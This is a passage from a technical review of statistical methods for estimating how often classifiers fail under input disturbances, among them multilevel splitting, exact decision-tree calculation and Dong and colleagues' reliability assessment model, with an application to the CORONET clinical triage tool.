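Webb and colleagues first tested splitting on a small network where they knew which failures were possible. The network takes six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide, and other researchers had specified 500 properties it should satisfy. Formal verification, which proves mathematically whether any violation exists, had shown that the network could violate 172 of the properties but not the other 328.

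Splitting found a violation for all 172 and returned zero for all 328. Simple Monte Carlo, with ten billion runs per property, also returned zero for all 328 but missed 8 of the rarest violations. Splitting typically took three seconds, and simple Monte Carlo took three minutes. The 8 missed violations are better evidence for splitting than the difference in time, which partly reflects the design of the test, because simple Monte Carlo used all ten billion runs even on properties where a few thousand would have been enough.

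Changing the number of samples between 1,000 and 100,000 made no visible difference to the average estimate. In theory, keeping a larger share of the samples at each level reduces the variance, but in practice keeping 25% or 50% instead of 10% biased the estimates for rarer failures. With 10% kept, even 100 moves were usually enough for this network.

Splitting needed more moves for image classifiers. For MNIST digits, which have 784 pixels, 250 moves gave acceptable accuracy and 1,000 gave high accuracy. CIFAR-10 photographs have about four times as many inputs and needed more moves for similar accuracy. On the classifier with two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, and its estimates agreed with those from the hour-long simple Monte Carlo runs. These comparisons cover only failures common enough for simple Monte Carlo to measure, so they do not show that splitting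 is accurate for rarer ones.

Another experiment shows why a probability can be more useful than a certificate of worst-case robustness. Webb and colleagues tracked an MNIST classifier during training to withstand disturbances of up to 0.1 per pixel. The classifier was already mostly robust to disturbances of that size before this training began. The training improved its robustness to disturbances of 0.2, but its robustness to disturbances of 0.3 began to fall after about 20 passes through the data. The certification method used for comparison could not check the two larger sizes because it ran out of memory.

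### Fewer samples, and estimates that come out too low

*Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2021) uses a variant that needs less computation, called the "last particle" method. At each step, the method discards only the sample with the lowest score, replaces it with a copy of another, then moves the copy by a random walk. With N samples, each step multiplies the running estimate by 1 − 1/N.

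Tit and colleagues use the method to decide whether p is below a critical probability chosen by the user, and they stop after a fixed number of steps. With two samples, a critical probability of 10⁻³⁰ and a 1% limit on the chance of wrongly passing a model whose p exceeds it, 167 steps are enough. The number of steps grows with the logarithm of 1/p, whereas the computation needed for simple Monte Carlo grows in proportion to 1/p. They put the total computation at about one ten-thousandth of what Webb and colleagues' usual settings require. The 1% limit holds only if each random walk is long enough to produce a sample independent of its starting point.

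In 225 checks of networks that help aircraft avoid collisions, the method passed all 107 cases that a formal verifier had proved safe. It also passed 9 cases that the verifier had rejected. Tit and colleagues attribute these 9 passes to failure probabilities below their limit of 10⁻⁵⁰. The method would also have passed these cases if its random walk had never reached the failing inputs, even if failures were more common.

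Two samples are far too few to estimate a failure probability, though they may be enough for a pass-or-fail result. Suppose p is 0.00001 and every random walk works perfectly. The number of steps before both samples fail varies around 23, and the estimate is one half raised to that number. The estimate is correct on average, but about half of the repetitions give 0.00000012 or less, about one-eightieth of the true value. A few very high estimates bring the average up to the true value. To get the relative error down to 10%, the evaluator would need about 1,160 samples and 13,000 steps, with a whole random walk at every step.

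The other versions of splitting have the same tendency, though it is weaker when they use many samples. This is a safety concern because an evaluator who runs the algorithm once will probably underestimate the tool's failure probability. Averaging the probabilities from repeated runs helps, but averaging their logarithms does not, because it gives the rare high estimates too little weight.

Using too few moves makes the problem worse. In *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (Tit, Furon and Rousset, 2023), the same researchers tested Webb and colleagues' algorithm on an MNIST image. A much longer simulation gave a reference failure probability of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶. With 20 moves per level, the algorithm's estimates were far too low, and they approached the reference value only with at least 500 moves. For an ordinary photograph classified by ResNet18, the reference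 value was about one in 90 million, but the algorithm returned zero even with large numbers of samples and moves.

### Following the gradient

The 2023 paper addresses this by moving the samples in a better direction. A random walk proposes changes in random directions, and most of these changes do little to bring an input with hundreds of dimensions closer to failure. A neural network can also supply the gradient of its score, which is the direction in which a small change to the input raises the score fastest.

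To use the gradient, Tit and colleagues replace the sharp levels with a gradual weighting. An input whose score is V below zero gets the weight e^(−βV). β starts at zero, so every input has the same weight and the samples follow the original disturbance model. As β increases in stages, inputs far from failure get less and less weight, until only failing inputs remain. The probability is again a product, now of the average changes in weight from one stage to the next.

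Between stages, the algorithm moves each sample using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the sample as a ball rolling over a landscape where inputs close to failure lie low. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path for a few steps, and accepts or rejects the endpoint. A simpler version that takes one step per push did about as well or slightly better.

On the MNIST image with the failure probability of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, ten moves using gradients were enough, while the random walk needed at least 500. The gradient-based estimates also varied much less. Tit and colleagues counted each gradient as two model runs, so the comparison is reasonably fair. The advantage was smaller for more common failures. On a simple linear model with a true failure probability of one in a million, the advantage disappeared once the random-walk methods had enough runs.

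Other researchers avoid sampling. Zhao describes one such method, PROVEN, which encloses a network's output between two linear functions of the input and uses them to derive a guaranteed bound on the failure probability. Zhao's guide lists estimators published from 2019 to 2024, nearly all of which were tested on images. Zhao also notes that no benchmark for them existed at the time. PRBench has appeared since, but it compares training methods rather than estimators. Most claims that an estimator is better than another therefore rest on tests chosen by its developers.

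### Learning the score from examples

Some failures have no obvious score. Wang and colleagues propose a method called SCARCE that learns one from examples. A neural network, the encoder, turns each input into a short list of numbers, and the developer trains it to separate failing inputs from normal ones. A simple geometric rule then scores a new input by how close its numbers are to those of the failures. The rest works like ordinary splitting, with each level keeping about a tenth of the samples.

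Wang and colleagues tested SCARCE on 100 MNIST images. They used a million random disturbances of each image to get a reference failure probability, which averaged 0.403%. The five best scoring rules gave average estimates between 0.402% and 0.403%, while a conventional version of splitting gave 0.964%. SCARCE used about 50% more model runs than the conventional version.

The test provides little evidence about rare failures. At a failure probability of 0.4%, simple Monte Carlo reaches a relative error of 10% with about 25,000 runs, so splitting is unnecessary. The encoder also has to learn from labelled failures. If one disturbance in 100,000 causes a failure, collecting 100 examples by random sampling takes about ten million runs, which is enough to estimate the probability without an encoder. The method could still save work if failures found on some patients help the encoder recognize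 failures on others, or if labelled examples already exist.

SCARCE has a mathematical guarantee against large overestimates. Under its assumptions, there is at most a 5% chance that the estimate is ever 20 or more times the true probability of reaching the levels that the algorithm chose. The guarantee doesn't limit underestimates, which worry a hospital more, so it doesn't support a safety claim.

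### Exact calculation for a decision tree

Some clinical models are simple enough for the evaluator to calculate the failure probability exactly. A decision tree applies a series of tests, such as whether A is above 0.5, and each path through the tests ends in a leaf, which holds the output. Since every test compares one variable with one threshold, each leaf corresponds to a box in the space of possible inputs.

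If the disturbance is uniform within a radius r of each measurement, the disturbed inputs also fill a box. The failure probability is the share of this box that lies in leaves with a failing output. For each of these leaves, the evaluator finds how much of each variable's range falls inside the leaf, divides it by the full range of 2r, and multiplies the results together. Adding up the products for all the failing leaves gives the exact failure probability. A tree with 50 leaves and ten variables requires calculating at most 500 overlaps, which a computer does almost instantly.

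Suppose a tree's output changes only if A exceeds 0.5 and B exceeds 0.7, and a patient has A = 0.46 and B = 0.65. With a radius of 0.10, A ranges from 0.36 to 0.56, and 30% of that range (0.06 of 0.20) lies above its threshold. B ranges from 0.55 to 0.75, and 25% of that range lies above its threshold. The failure probability is 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075.

| Radius | Share of A's range above 0.5 | Share of B's range above 0.7 | Failure probability |
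|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 30% | 25% | 0.075 |
| 0.06 | 16.7% | 8.3% | about 0.014 |
| 0.05 | 10% | 0% | exactly 0 |

With a radius of 0.06, an evaluator who drew 100 random disturbances would have about a one in four chance of seeing no failures and reporting a failure probability of zero. With 1,000 disturbances, the estimate would usually fall between 0.7% and 2.1%.

With a radius of 0.05, sampling always gives an estimate of zero, which is correct. But the evaluator cannot tell from the estimate whether failures are impossible or the sample just missed them. If the radius were 0.0501, the true probability would be about 0.0001, and 1,000 disturbances would still give an estimate of zero about 90% of the time. The exact calculation distinguishes the two cases. It also proves that the tree is worst-case robust for this patient at a radius of 0.05, since B can never rise above 0.7.

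The same method works for other disturbance models, as long as the errors in different variables are independent. The evaluator replaces each share of the range with the probability that the disturbed variable falls inside the leaf. A Gaussian error with the same standard deviation as the uniform error of radius 0.05 gives a failure probability of about 0.35% instead of zero, because Gaussian errors have no fixed limit. For a yes-or-no entry, the probability is the chance that someone ticked the wrong box. If the errors are correlated, as with a diluted sample, the evaluator can't multiply the probabilities and may have to go back to sampling.

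Dong and colleagues suggest a related shortcut for models that are too complicated for a full calculation. Formal verification may be able to prove the model correct in part of the disturbance box. If the disturbance is uniform and the evaluator counts everything outside that part as failing, the estimated failure probability cannot be too low, though it may be much too high.

### Why splitting suits trees badly

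A tree's output is constant within each leaf and jumps at the boundary, so splitting has no gradual change in score to follow. In the example, the score takes only two values, one for "unchanged" and one for "changed". A patient whose B has risen to 0.699 gets the same score as one whose B is still 0.65. Webb and colleagues assume a continuous distribution of scores when they argue that splitting is unbiased, and Cérou and Guyader make a similar assumption at every level.

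With a radius of 0.06 and 1,000 samples, about 14 samples would fail at first. The 100th-highest score would belong to a sample that hasn't failed, so the algorithm would set the level at "unchanged", which every sample meets. It would discard no samples and multiply the estimate by 1. Every later round would do the same, so the estimate would never fall and the stopping rule would never apply.

Breaking ties at random, so that exactly 100 samples are kept each round, would not fix this. The estimate would fall tenfold every round, although most of the samples kept would be no closer to failing. With enough moves, the random walk would spread them over the whole box again, and the algorithm would eventually return zero even though the failure probability is 1.4%.

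Splitting could use a better score, such as the distance to the nearest failing leaf, but anyone who can list the failing leaves can usually do the exact calculation instead. The gradient method doesn't help either, and Tit and colleagues state that it cannot be applied to random forests, which average the outputs of many trees.

The failure probability is harder to calculate exactly for a random forest. The output is constant only within a region where one leaf from each tree overlaps, and a forest of 100 trees with 50 leaves each has 50¹⁰⁰ possible combinations of leaves. Most of these combinations are empty or lie outside the disturbance box, so an exact calculation may still be possible for a small forest and a small disturbance. In a larger forest, the average of many trees takes many more values than a single tree, which gives splitting more intermediate levels to use. *Rare-Event Simulation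 for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors* (2020) addresses such models. If the forest has few inputs and runs quickly, simple Monte Carlo is easier because it does not need a score.

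## From single patients to everyone the tool will see

A local failure probability describes one patient, but a hospital deciding whether to install a tool needs a figure for all the patients it expects. Dong and colleagues calculate this figure from local failure probabilities, using what they call a reliability assessment model. The evaluator divides the space of possible inputs into small cells, estimates how often the tool fails in each cell, and averages the results, giving more weight to cells that contain more patients. The model's developers first tested it on artificial data and images, and researchers later tried it on CORONET.

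The calculation has the same form as the one for the three groups of patients at hospitals A and B. If λᵢ is the failure probability in cell i and Opᵢ is that cell's share of the operational profile, then:

pmi = λ₁Op₁ + λ₂Op₂ + … + λₘOpₘ

Here the number of cells, m, can run into the thousands, and the evaluator has to estimate both numbers for every cell.

### Estimating the two numbers for each cell

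Dong and colleagues explain the method with points in a square with sides of length 1. A classifier predicts each point's class from its two coordinates, which could stand for two rescaled blood test results.

The evaluator first chooses the cell size. Each cell should be small enough that everything in it has the same true label, so its width depends on r-separation. In the example, the estimate of r is 0.004013 and the cells are 0.004 wide, which makes 250 × 250, or 62,500, cells.

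The second step is to estimate each cell's share of the operational profile. Simply counting the recorded points in each cell would give zero for most cells, because there are so many of them. The evaluator instead uses kernel density estimation, which puts a small smooth bump on every recorded point and averages the bumps. For one variable, the estimated density at x is:

Op(x) ≈ (1 / nh) × Σ K((x − Xⱼ) / h)

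The Xⱼ are the n recorded points, K is the shape of the bump (often a bell curve), and h is its width. The estimate has a spike at each recorded patient and almost nothing in between if h is too small, and it blurs distinct groups of patients together if h is too large. The cell's share is roughly the density at its centre multiplied by its area, which is 0.004² = 0.000016. A cell with a density of 1.5 at its centre therefore has a share of about 0.000024.

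Estimating the shares requires only the inputs, so a hospital can use records of patients whose outcomes it does not know.

For the third step, the evaluator draws random inputs from each cell, runs the classifier on them, and counts the share that get the wrong label. This is simple Monte Carlo, with the cell in place of the disturbance model. It requires a true label for the cell, and Dong and colleagues distinguish three cases:

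- If the cell contains recorded points that all have the same label, the cell takes that label.
- If the cell contains points with different labels, the evaluator sets its failure probability to 1.
- If the cell is empty, the evaluator runs the classifier on random inputs from the cell and takes the label that it predicts most often.

Finally, the evaluator multiplies the two numbers for each cell and adds up the products.

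Because the tool determines the failure probabilities and the hospital determines only the shares, hospital B could reuse the failure probabilities that a developer calculated for hospital A and replace the shares, provided the right labels are the same at both places. The products also show which cells contribute most to the pmi, so a developer knows where an improvement would help the most patients.

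### The mean, the variance and the upper bound

Both numbers for each cell are estimates, so Dong and colleagues carry their uncertainty through to the total. Writing E for an estimate and V for its variance, they use:

E[λ] = Σ E[λᵢ] E[Opᵢ]

V[λ] = Σ ( E[λᵢ]² V[Opᵢ] + E[Opᵢ]² V[λᵢ] + V[λᵢ] V[Opᵢ] )

upper bound = E[λ] + z √V[λ]

In the variance formula, the first term comes from uncertainty about how many patients fall in the cell, the second from uncertainty about how often the tool fails there, and the third from both together. The number z is 1.645 for a 95% bound and 1.96 for a 97.5% bound.

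The three patient groups at hospital A can serve as large cells. The table adds invented standard deviations to their shares and failure probabilities.

| Patient group | Failure probability (± standard deviation) | Share of patients (± standard deviation) | Contribution to pmi | Contribution to variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements near normal | 2% ± 0.4% | 70% ± 2% | 1.4% | 0.0000080 |
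| Measurements moderately abnormal | 8% ± 1% | 25% ± 2% | 2.0% | 0.0000089 |
| On a treatment that distorts blood counts | 30% ± 5% | 5% ± 1% | 1.5% | 0.0000155 |
| Total | | | 4.9% | 0.0000324 |

The square root of 0.0000324 is about 0.0057, or 0.57%. The 97.5% upper bound is therefore 4.9% + 1.96 × 0.57%, or about 6.0%. The smallest group accounts for almost half the variance, so the hospital could lower the bound most effectively by studying more of those patients.

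### The version for images

The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs. With 250 intervals per variable, a tool with twelve measurements would need about 6 × 10²⁸ cells. Even with ten intervals per variable, it would need a trillion. Covering the whole space is infeasible for an image with thousands of pixels, so Dong and colleagues sample regions instead.

They first compress the images with a variational autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one turns an image into a short list of numbers and the other rebuilds the image from the list. The list has 8 numbers for each MNIST digit and 16 for each CIFAR-10 photograph. Kernel density estimation on these lists gives each image in the data set a weight, wᵢ, which is high if the data set contains many similar images.

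The second network then rebuilds each image from its list, and the region around the rebuilt image takes the place of a cell. The region contains every image that differs from it by no more than a set amount in any pixel. That amount has to be smaller than r, and it was 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The evaluator picks k of the regions at random and estimates the failure probability in each by adaptive multilevel splitting. The pmi is then a weighted average:

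E[λ] = Σ wᵢ E[λᵢ] / Σ wᵢ

V[λ] = (1 / (k − 1)) × ( Σ wᵢ E[λᵢ]² / Σ wᵢ − E[λ]² )

The upper bound follows from the same formula as before. One region took 0.43 seconds for MNIST and 6.74 seconds for CIFAR-10, so a sample of 1,000 CIFAR-10 regions would take just under two hours.

Unlike the cells in the square, these regions leave most of the input space uncovered. Each region surrounds an image in the data set, so any kind of image missing from the data set has no region and doesn't affect the estimate.

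### Seven assumptions

Dong and colleagues list seven assumptions behind the model and discuss how far each can be defended.

| Assumption | Their defence |
|---|---|
| 1. Inputs with different true labels are separated, and the existing data are enough to estimate r. | They expect this of any real classification problem. They accept that the estimate of r is imperfect, and they count cells with mixed labels as failing. |
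| 2. The data are a random sample from the operational profile. | They concede that this may be false. An evaluator can estimate the profile from other records, which need no labels. |
| 3. Everything in a sufficiently small cell has the same true label. | This follows from the first assumption. |
| 4. In every cell, the classifier does better than random guessing. | A classifier that is good overall should rarely be wrong in an empty cell. They call the assumption strong if there are regions where the classifier does very badly, and suggest paying people to label inputs there. |
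| 5. Inputs are spread evenly within each cell. | Webb and colleagues assume the same. An evaluator with evidence for another distribution can use that instead. |
| 6. The estimates for all the cells are independent of one another. | This keeps the mathematics manageable, and other reliability models that divide up the input space also assume it. |
| 7. In the image version, the uncertainty comes mainly from which regions were sampled. | They treat errors in the weights and in the local failure probabilities as negligible by comparison. |

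The first and third assumptions fail for patients with identical records but different outcomes.

The sixth assumption cannot be exactly true, because the shares of all the cells add up to 1. If the estimate for one cell is too high, the estimates for some others must be too low. The bumps in kernel density estimation also extend over several neighbouring cells, so the errors in those cells tend to go in the same direction. Labelling errors are worse, because a classifier that is wrong throughout an empty cell is probably also wrong in the cells next to it. Adding up thousands of cells will not make such errors cancel out.

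### A pmi below the error rate

Dong and colleagues tested the model on the example in the square and on two more artificial data sets, one with relatively sparse training data and one with dense. The test error is the share of test points the classifier got wrong. The unweighted average treats every cell as equally common. The last column is calculated from their figures.

| Data set | Test error | Unweighted average over cells | pmi | Test error divided by pmi |
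|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 3.7 |
| Sparse | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 9.7 |
| Dense | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 1.5 |

In the main example, the pmi is 64% higher than the unweighted average. Dong and colleagues explain that the classifier makes most of its mistakes near the boundary between the classes, which runs close to the middle of the square, where the data are densest. In the sparse data set, the points are spread more evenly, so weighting makes little difference.

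The gap between the pmi and the test error is harder to explain. The second assumption is that the data are a random sample from the operational profile. If that sample includes the test points, the share of them that the classifier gets wrong is already an estimate of the pmi. An earlier workshop paper on the same model, *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* (2021), acknowledges that ordinary accuracy testing gives a maximum-likelihood estimate of the pmi, the value that makes the test result most probable. The two methods should therefore roughly agree, but in the main example one gives 1.8% and the other 0.49%.

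Chance is unlikely to explain the difference unless the test set was small. With 1,000 test points, an error rate of 1.8% means 18 mistakes. If the true pmi were 0.49%, the probability of 18 or more mistakes would be less than one in 100,000.

A classifier that gets 1.8% of random inputs from the profile wrong has a pmi of 1.8%, however robust it is. Dong and colleagues, however, describe the pmi as a middle point between the test error and the low average over cells, which they take as a sign that the classifier is robust.

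### When the classifier labels its own test

The rule for empty cells could produce this kind of gap. In an empty cell, the evaluator takes the classifier's most common prediction as the truth and counts how often the classifier's predictions differ from it. If the classifier wrongly predicts "discharge" for every patient in the cell, the true failure probability is 100% and the estimate is zero. If it wrongly predicts "discharge" for 90% of them, the true value is 90% and the estimate is 10%. With two classes, the estimate for an empty cell can never exceed 50%.

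A tool that sends every patient home would therefore get a failure probability of zero in every empty cell. Dong and colleagues' own objection to the classifier that labels every image "dog" applies here, because the evaluator compares the outputs with each other rather than with the true labels.

The fourth assumption is that the classifier beats random guessing in every cell, which rules out such cases. For two classes, this means it is right more than half the time in each cell. But whether it does so is part of what the evaluator set out to measure, and a low overall error rate does not establish it. A tool with an error rate of 1.8% could still make most of its mistakes in a few cells where it is nearly always wrong.

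A simple example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that points are spread evenly over the square and that the true class changes at a horizontal coordinate of 0.500. The classifier has learned a boundary at 0.518, so it misclassifies every point between the two lines, and its pmi is 0.018. The cells are 0.004 wide, so four whole columns of cells lie between the lines, and the classifier's boundary cuts a fifth in half.

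If all these cells are empty, the majority vote gives the wrong label to every cell in the four whole columns, and those columns contribute nothing to the estimate. Only the fifth column contributes, because half of each cell there disagrees with the other half. It adds 0.5 × 0.004 = 0.002, so the estimated pmi is one-ninth of the true value.

Recorded points with correct labels reveal the mistake in the cells that contain them. The table shows the average estimate for different numbers of labelled points scattered at random over the 62,500 cells.

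| Labelled points | Share of cells with at least one point | Average estimate of pmi (true value 0.0180) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0020 |
| 10,000 | 15% | 0.0044 |
| 100,000 | 80% | 0.0148 |
| 1,000,000 | almost 100% | 0.0180 |

An evaluator with 10,000 labelled test points could run the classifier on all of them. It would misclassify about 180, which gives an estimated error rate of 1.8%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.5% to 2.1%. Dividing the same data into cells gives an estimate about four times too low.

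The three artificial data sets fit this explanation, since the gap is largest for sparse data and smallest for dense data. But they also differ in other ways, including their classifiers' error rates, so they don't prove that the majority vote causes the gap. The gap may also arise because some of the labelled points were training points. The classifier in the main example got only 0.05% of its training points wrong, so cells labelled from those points would mostly look safe.

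The problem would probably be worse in a hospital. A tool with a dozen measurements has far more cells than any hospital has patients, so almost all the cells would be empty, including those for unusual patients, about whom a doctor most needs independent evidence. The evaluator could follow the cautious rule for mixed cells and count every empty cell as failing, but then the estimated probability of failure would be close to 100% for almost any tool.

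Asking clinicians to label inputs from empty cells would be better. If the evaluator picks those inputs according to the operational profile, the result is an ordinary accuracy test on the part of the profile that the data didn't cover.

Sampling within cells can still add information when the test set contains no failures. Two classifiers might both get all 1,000 test patients right, while only one of them fails on a small share of the inputs close to those patients. Both have zero test error, but their local failure probabilities differ.

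### An upper bound that does not match its formula

Dong and colleagues also give a 97.5% upper confidence bound for each artificial data set. For the main example, they report an estimate of 0.004891, a variance of 0.000004 and an upper bound of 0.004899. These figures are inconsistent. A variance of 0.000004 means a standard deviation of 0.002, so adding 1.96 standard deviations (0.00392) to the estimate should give a bound of about 0.0088.

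The bound does fit if 0.000004 is the standard deviation, because adding 1.96 × 0.000004, or about 0.000008, to the estimate gives 0.004899. The bounds for the other two data sets also fit this way, apart from small differences in the last digit that could be due to rounding.

| Data set | Estimate | Figure given as the variance | Bound given | Bound if the figure is a variance | Bound if it is a standard deviation |
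|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 0.004891 | 0.000004 | 0.004899 | 0.0088 | 0.004899 |
| Sparse | 0.008290 | 0.000014 | 0.008319 | 0.0156 | 0.008317 |
| Dense | 0.005249 | 0.000002 | 0.005252 | 0.0080 | 0.005253 |

The most likely explanation is that the column has the wrong heading. Under the independence assumption, errors in 62,500 small cells mostly cancel out, so the variance should be tiny. If the cells all had equal shares and those shares were known exactly, a variance of 0.000004 would require every cell's failure probability to be as uncertain as a coin toss. But most cells lie far from the boundary, where the classifier's predictions almost always agree.

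The discrepancy appears in several versions of the paper. The workshop paper has the same three rows. The authors revised the longer paper in October 2022, and *ACM Transactions on Embedded Computing Systems* published it in 2023. The accepted manuscript still contains both the figures and the formula.

A reader who relies on the column heading would get the wrong bound, but correcting the heading leaves a more serious problem. The reported bound is only 0.2% higher than the estimate, which suggests very high precision, yet the test error is 3.7 times as high. The variance accounts for chance in the Monte Carlo samples and uncertainty in the density, but not for the possibility that thousands of cells have the wrong label. Even the larger bound of 0.0088 is less than half the test error in the main example.

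### MNIST and CIFAR-10, before and after adversarial training

For images, Dong and colleagues report that adversarial training cut the pmi from 0.000474 to 0.000177 on MNIST and from 0.3152 to 0.0968 on CIFAR-10. These figures come from the first version of the paper. The table shows them beside the test errors that the accepted manuscript gives for classifiers with ordinary and adversarial training.

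| Images and training | Test error | pmi |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial training nearly doubled the test error but cut the pmi by more than two-thirds, so the two measures rank the classifiers differently. The difference probably comes from the fifth assumption, that inputs are spread evenly within each region. For an image, this means adding random noise of up to 0.1 to every pixel, and ordinary photographs do not look like that. The pmi of 31.5% therefore describes a classifier that receives very noisy photographs. Someone who chose the adversarially trained classifier for its lower pmi and used it on clean photographs would get about twice as many wrong labels.

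The MNIST regions contain even more noise than those for CIFAR-10, up to 0.3 per pixel, but the pmi is only about one-fiftieth of the test error. In the accepted manuscript, Dong and colleagues report that the equally weighted average over regions was higher than the test error, so the weights must have lowered the estimate by a factor of about 50 or more. Dong and colleagues attribute this to a very uneven operational profile.

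However, the weighting seems to count the profile twice. If the images are a random sample from the operational profile, as the second assumption states, common kinds of image already appear more often in the sample, so a plain average gives each kind the right weight. Multiplying by the density as well gives too much weight to typical images and too little to unusual ones, which a classifier is more likely to get wrong.

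In a random sample of 1,000 patients from hospital A, about 700 would have measurements near normal, 250 would have moderately abnormal ones, and 50 would be on the treatment that distorts blood counts. The plain average of their failure probabilities is 4.9%, which is the correct pmi. If the three groups occupy equally large parts of the input space, their densities are proportional to their shares of the sample, and an evaluator who also weights each patient by density gets an estimate of only 2.8%. The patients on the treatment, who make up 5% of the sample, then get less than 0.5% of the total weight.

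With the eight numbers that describe an MNIST digit, densities can vary far more than between these three groups, so the error can be much larger. The workshop paper also describes a simpler "naive" method, which takes the plain average of the local results over the test set. This method is right when the test set follows the operational profile. Density weights make sense if the data are spread evenly over the input space. For any other data set, the evaluator should weight each local result by the density of patients in the operational profile divided by the density of patients in the data.

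Very uneven weights also make the variance formula unreliable. If the evaluator samples 1,000 regions but ten of them carry almost all the weight, the estimate depends almost entirely on those ten, yet the formula still divides by 999. In the MNIST experiment, the variance oscillated as the number of sampled regions grew, which Dong and colleagues attributed to the uneven weights.

The choice of regions can affect the estimate more than the choice of classifier. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation* used only the k regions with the highest weights, with no random sample, and reported a pmi of 3.65% for MNIST and 23.4% for CIFAR-10. The MNIST figure is 77 times the one in the later paper. The classifiers may not have been identical, but a difference that large would be surprising between two ordinary digit classifiers. For comparison, adversarial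 training changed the MNIST figure by a factor of less than three.

### Generalisability times robustness

Dong and colleagues sum up their approach as reliability = generalisability × robustness. Generalisability is how well a classifier's performance carries over to the new inputs it will meet in use, which the model represents through the operational profile. The failure probability in each cell represents robustness.

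As a slogan, this is a useful correction to tests that measure only one of the two. It cannot be used to multiply two overall scores, because they would not show which patients the tool fails on. The multiplication has to be done separately in each cell. Suppose half the cells contain 90% of the patients, and a tool has a failure probability of 10% in one half and zero in the other. The average over cells is 5% either way, but the pmi is 9% if the failures are in the half with most of the patients and 1% if they are in the other half.

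The slogan also leaves out whether the output was right before anyone changed the input. Without labelled data, a tool can score well on both factors by making the same mistake across a large group of patients.

The product also does not distinguish between kinds of failure. Suppose two tools each have a pmi of 2%, but one wrongly admits 20 patients in every 1,000 while the other wrongly sends 20 home. The first tool's errors fill 20 beds unnecessarily, while the second's deny hospital care to 20 people who will become severely ill.

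## What tests on clinical models have found

Dong and colleagues tried their model on CORONET, a free online tool for cancer patients who come to hospital with symptoms of COVID-19. According to the tool's home page, *COVID-19 Risk in ONcology Evaluation Tool*, the user enters details about the patient, the cancer and the blood results. CORONET then recommends admission or discharge and displays what happened to the five most similar patients in its data. The difference between a needless admission and a dangerous discharge is therefore central to the tool. It considers only COVID-19, so a patient it recommends discharging may still need to be admitted because of the cancer.

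### How CORONET reaches a recommendation

Lee, Wysocki and colleagues (2022), in *Establishment of CORONET, COVID-19 Risk in Oncology Evaluation Tool*, built the current version of CORONET from the records of 920 patients in several countries. They scored each patient's eventual outcome from 0 to 3.

| Score | Outcome | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Discharged within 24 hours | 152 (16.5%) |
| 1 | Admitted, needed no oxygen | 232 (25.2%) |
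| 2 | Admitted, needed oxygen, survived | 265 (28.8%) |
| 3 | Died of COVID-19 | 271 (29.5%) |

The model is a random forest that predicts this score as a number such as 1.4. It has ten inputs. Four describe the patient's general state: age, the number of other illnesses, performance status (how well the patient copes with daily life) and NEWS2, a score that British hospitals calculate from vital signs. The other six are blood results: C-reactive protein (CRP, a marker of inflammation), albumin, platelets, neutrophils, lymphocytes, and the ratio of neutrophils to lymphocytes. NEWS2 contributes most to the predictions, followed by CRP and albumin.

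CORONET recommends admission at a predicted score of 1.0 or more and warns of severe disease at 2.3 or more. Lee and colleagues set the first cut-off low because they considered it worse to send home someone who will need oxygen than to admit someone unnecessarily. They therefore gave sensitivity three times the weight of specificity when choosing it. At 1.0, the tool would admit 85% of the patients who were admitted (sensitivity) and send home 56% of those who were discharged (specificity).

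### Three failure rates for the same tool

Lee and colleagues do not report a failure probability, but their figures are enough to calculate one. The result depends on what counts as a failure. The table compares CORONET with a useless tool that admits every patient.

| What counts as a failure | CORONET | Admitting everyone |
|---|---|---|
| The recommendation differs from what the hospital did | about 182 of 920 (20%) | 152 of 920 (17%) |
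| The recommendation differs from whether the patient needed oxygen or died | about 240 of 920 (26%) | 384 of 920 (42%) |
| The tool sends home a patient who needed oxygen or died | 28 of 920 (3.0%) | 0 |

The useless tool does slightly better than CORONET under the first definition, because the hospitals admitted most of these patients anyway. CORONET is clearly better under the second. The third definition counts only the dangerous errors, so comparing the two tools on it requires counting the beds as well.

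For the dangerous errors, the standard approximation gives a 95% interval from about 1.9% to 4.2%. The true figure could lie above this interval because Lee and colleagues had no data on what happened to patients after discharge, so anyone who went home and then became severely ill counts as a correct discharge. They also excluded patients missing more than one of five key measurements. Of the 1,743 patients whose records they collected, 1,530 had a laboratory-confirmed infection, and only 920 of those had records complete enough to use. The 3.0% therefore applies to patients with fairly complete records, but a busy emergency department also sees patients whose records are less complete.

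### New countries

Lee and colleagues then tested the tool, CORONET, on 282 patients from France, Denmark, the UK and Spain whose records they had not used to build it. It recommended admission for 94% of those who needed oxygen and 98% of those who died, much as before. But its specificity fell from 56% to 31%. It still caught most severe cases partly because it recommended admission for nearly everyone, including more than two-thirds of the patients these hospitals discharged.

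They also measured how well the score ranks patients, using the area under the curve (AUC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not, so 0.5 is no better than chance. For admission, the AUC fell from 0.82 in the original data to 0.69 in the new patients. It was 0.69 in France and 0.85 in Spain, though only 20 of the patients were Spanish.

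For oxygen, the AUC for all the new patients together was 0.69, lower than in any single country. This can happen when scores are generally higher in one country than in another. A model may rank patients correctly within Denmark and within the UK but give a mildly ill Dane a higher score than a severely ill Briton. Danish and French scores were significantly higher than British and Spanish ones, so a single cut-off of 1.0 would be stricter in some countries than in others.

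Incomplete records may be part of the reason. Some components of NEWS2 were consistently missing from the French and Danish data, and Lee and colleagues had to make assumptions to fill them in. The comparison between countries therefore reflects differences in record quality as well as differences in patients.

### New waves of the pandemic

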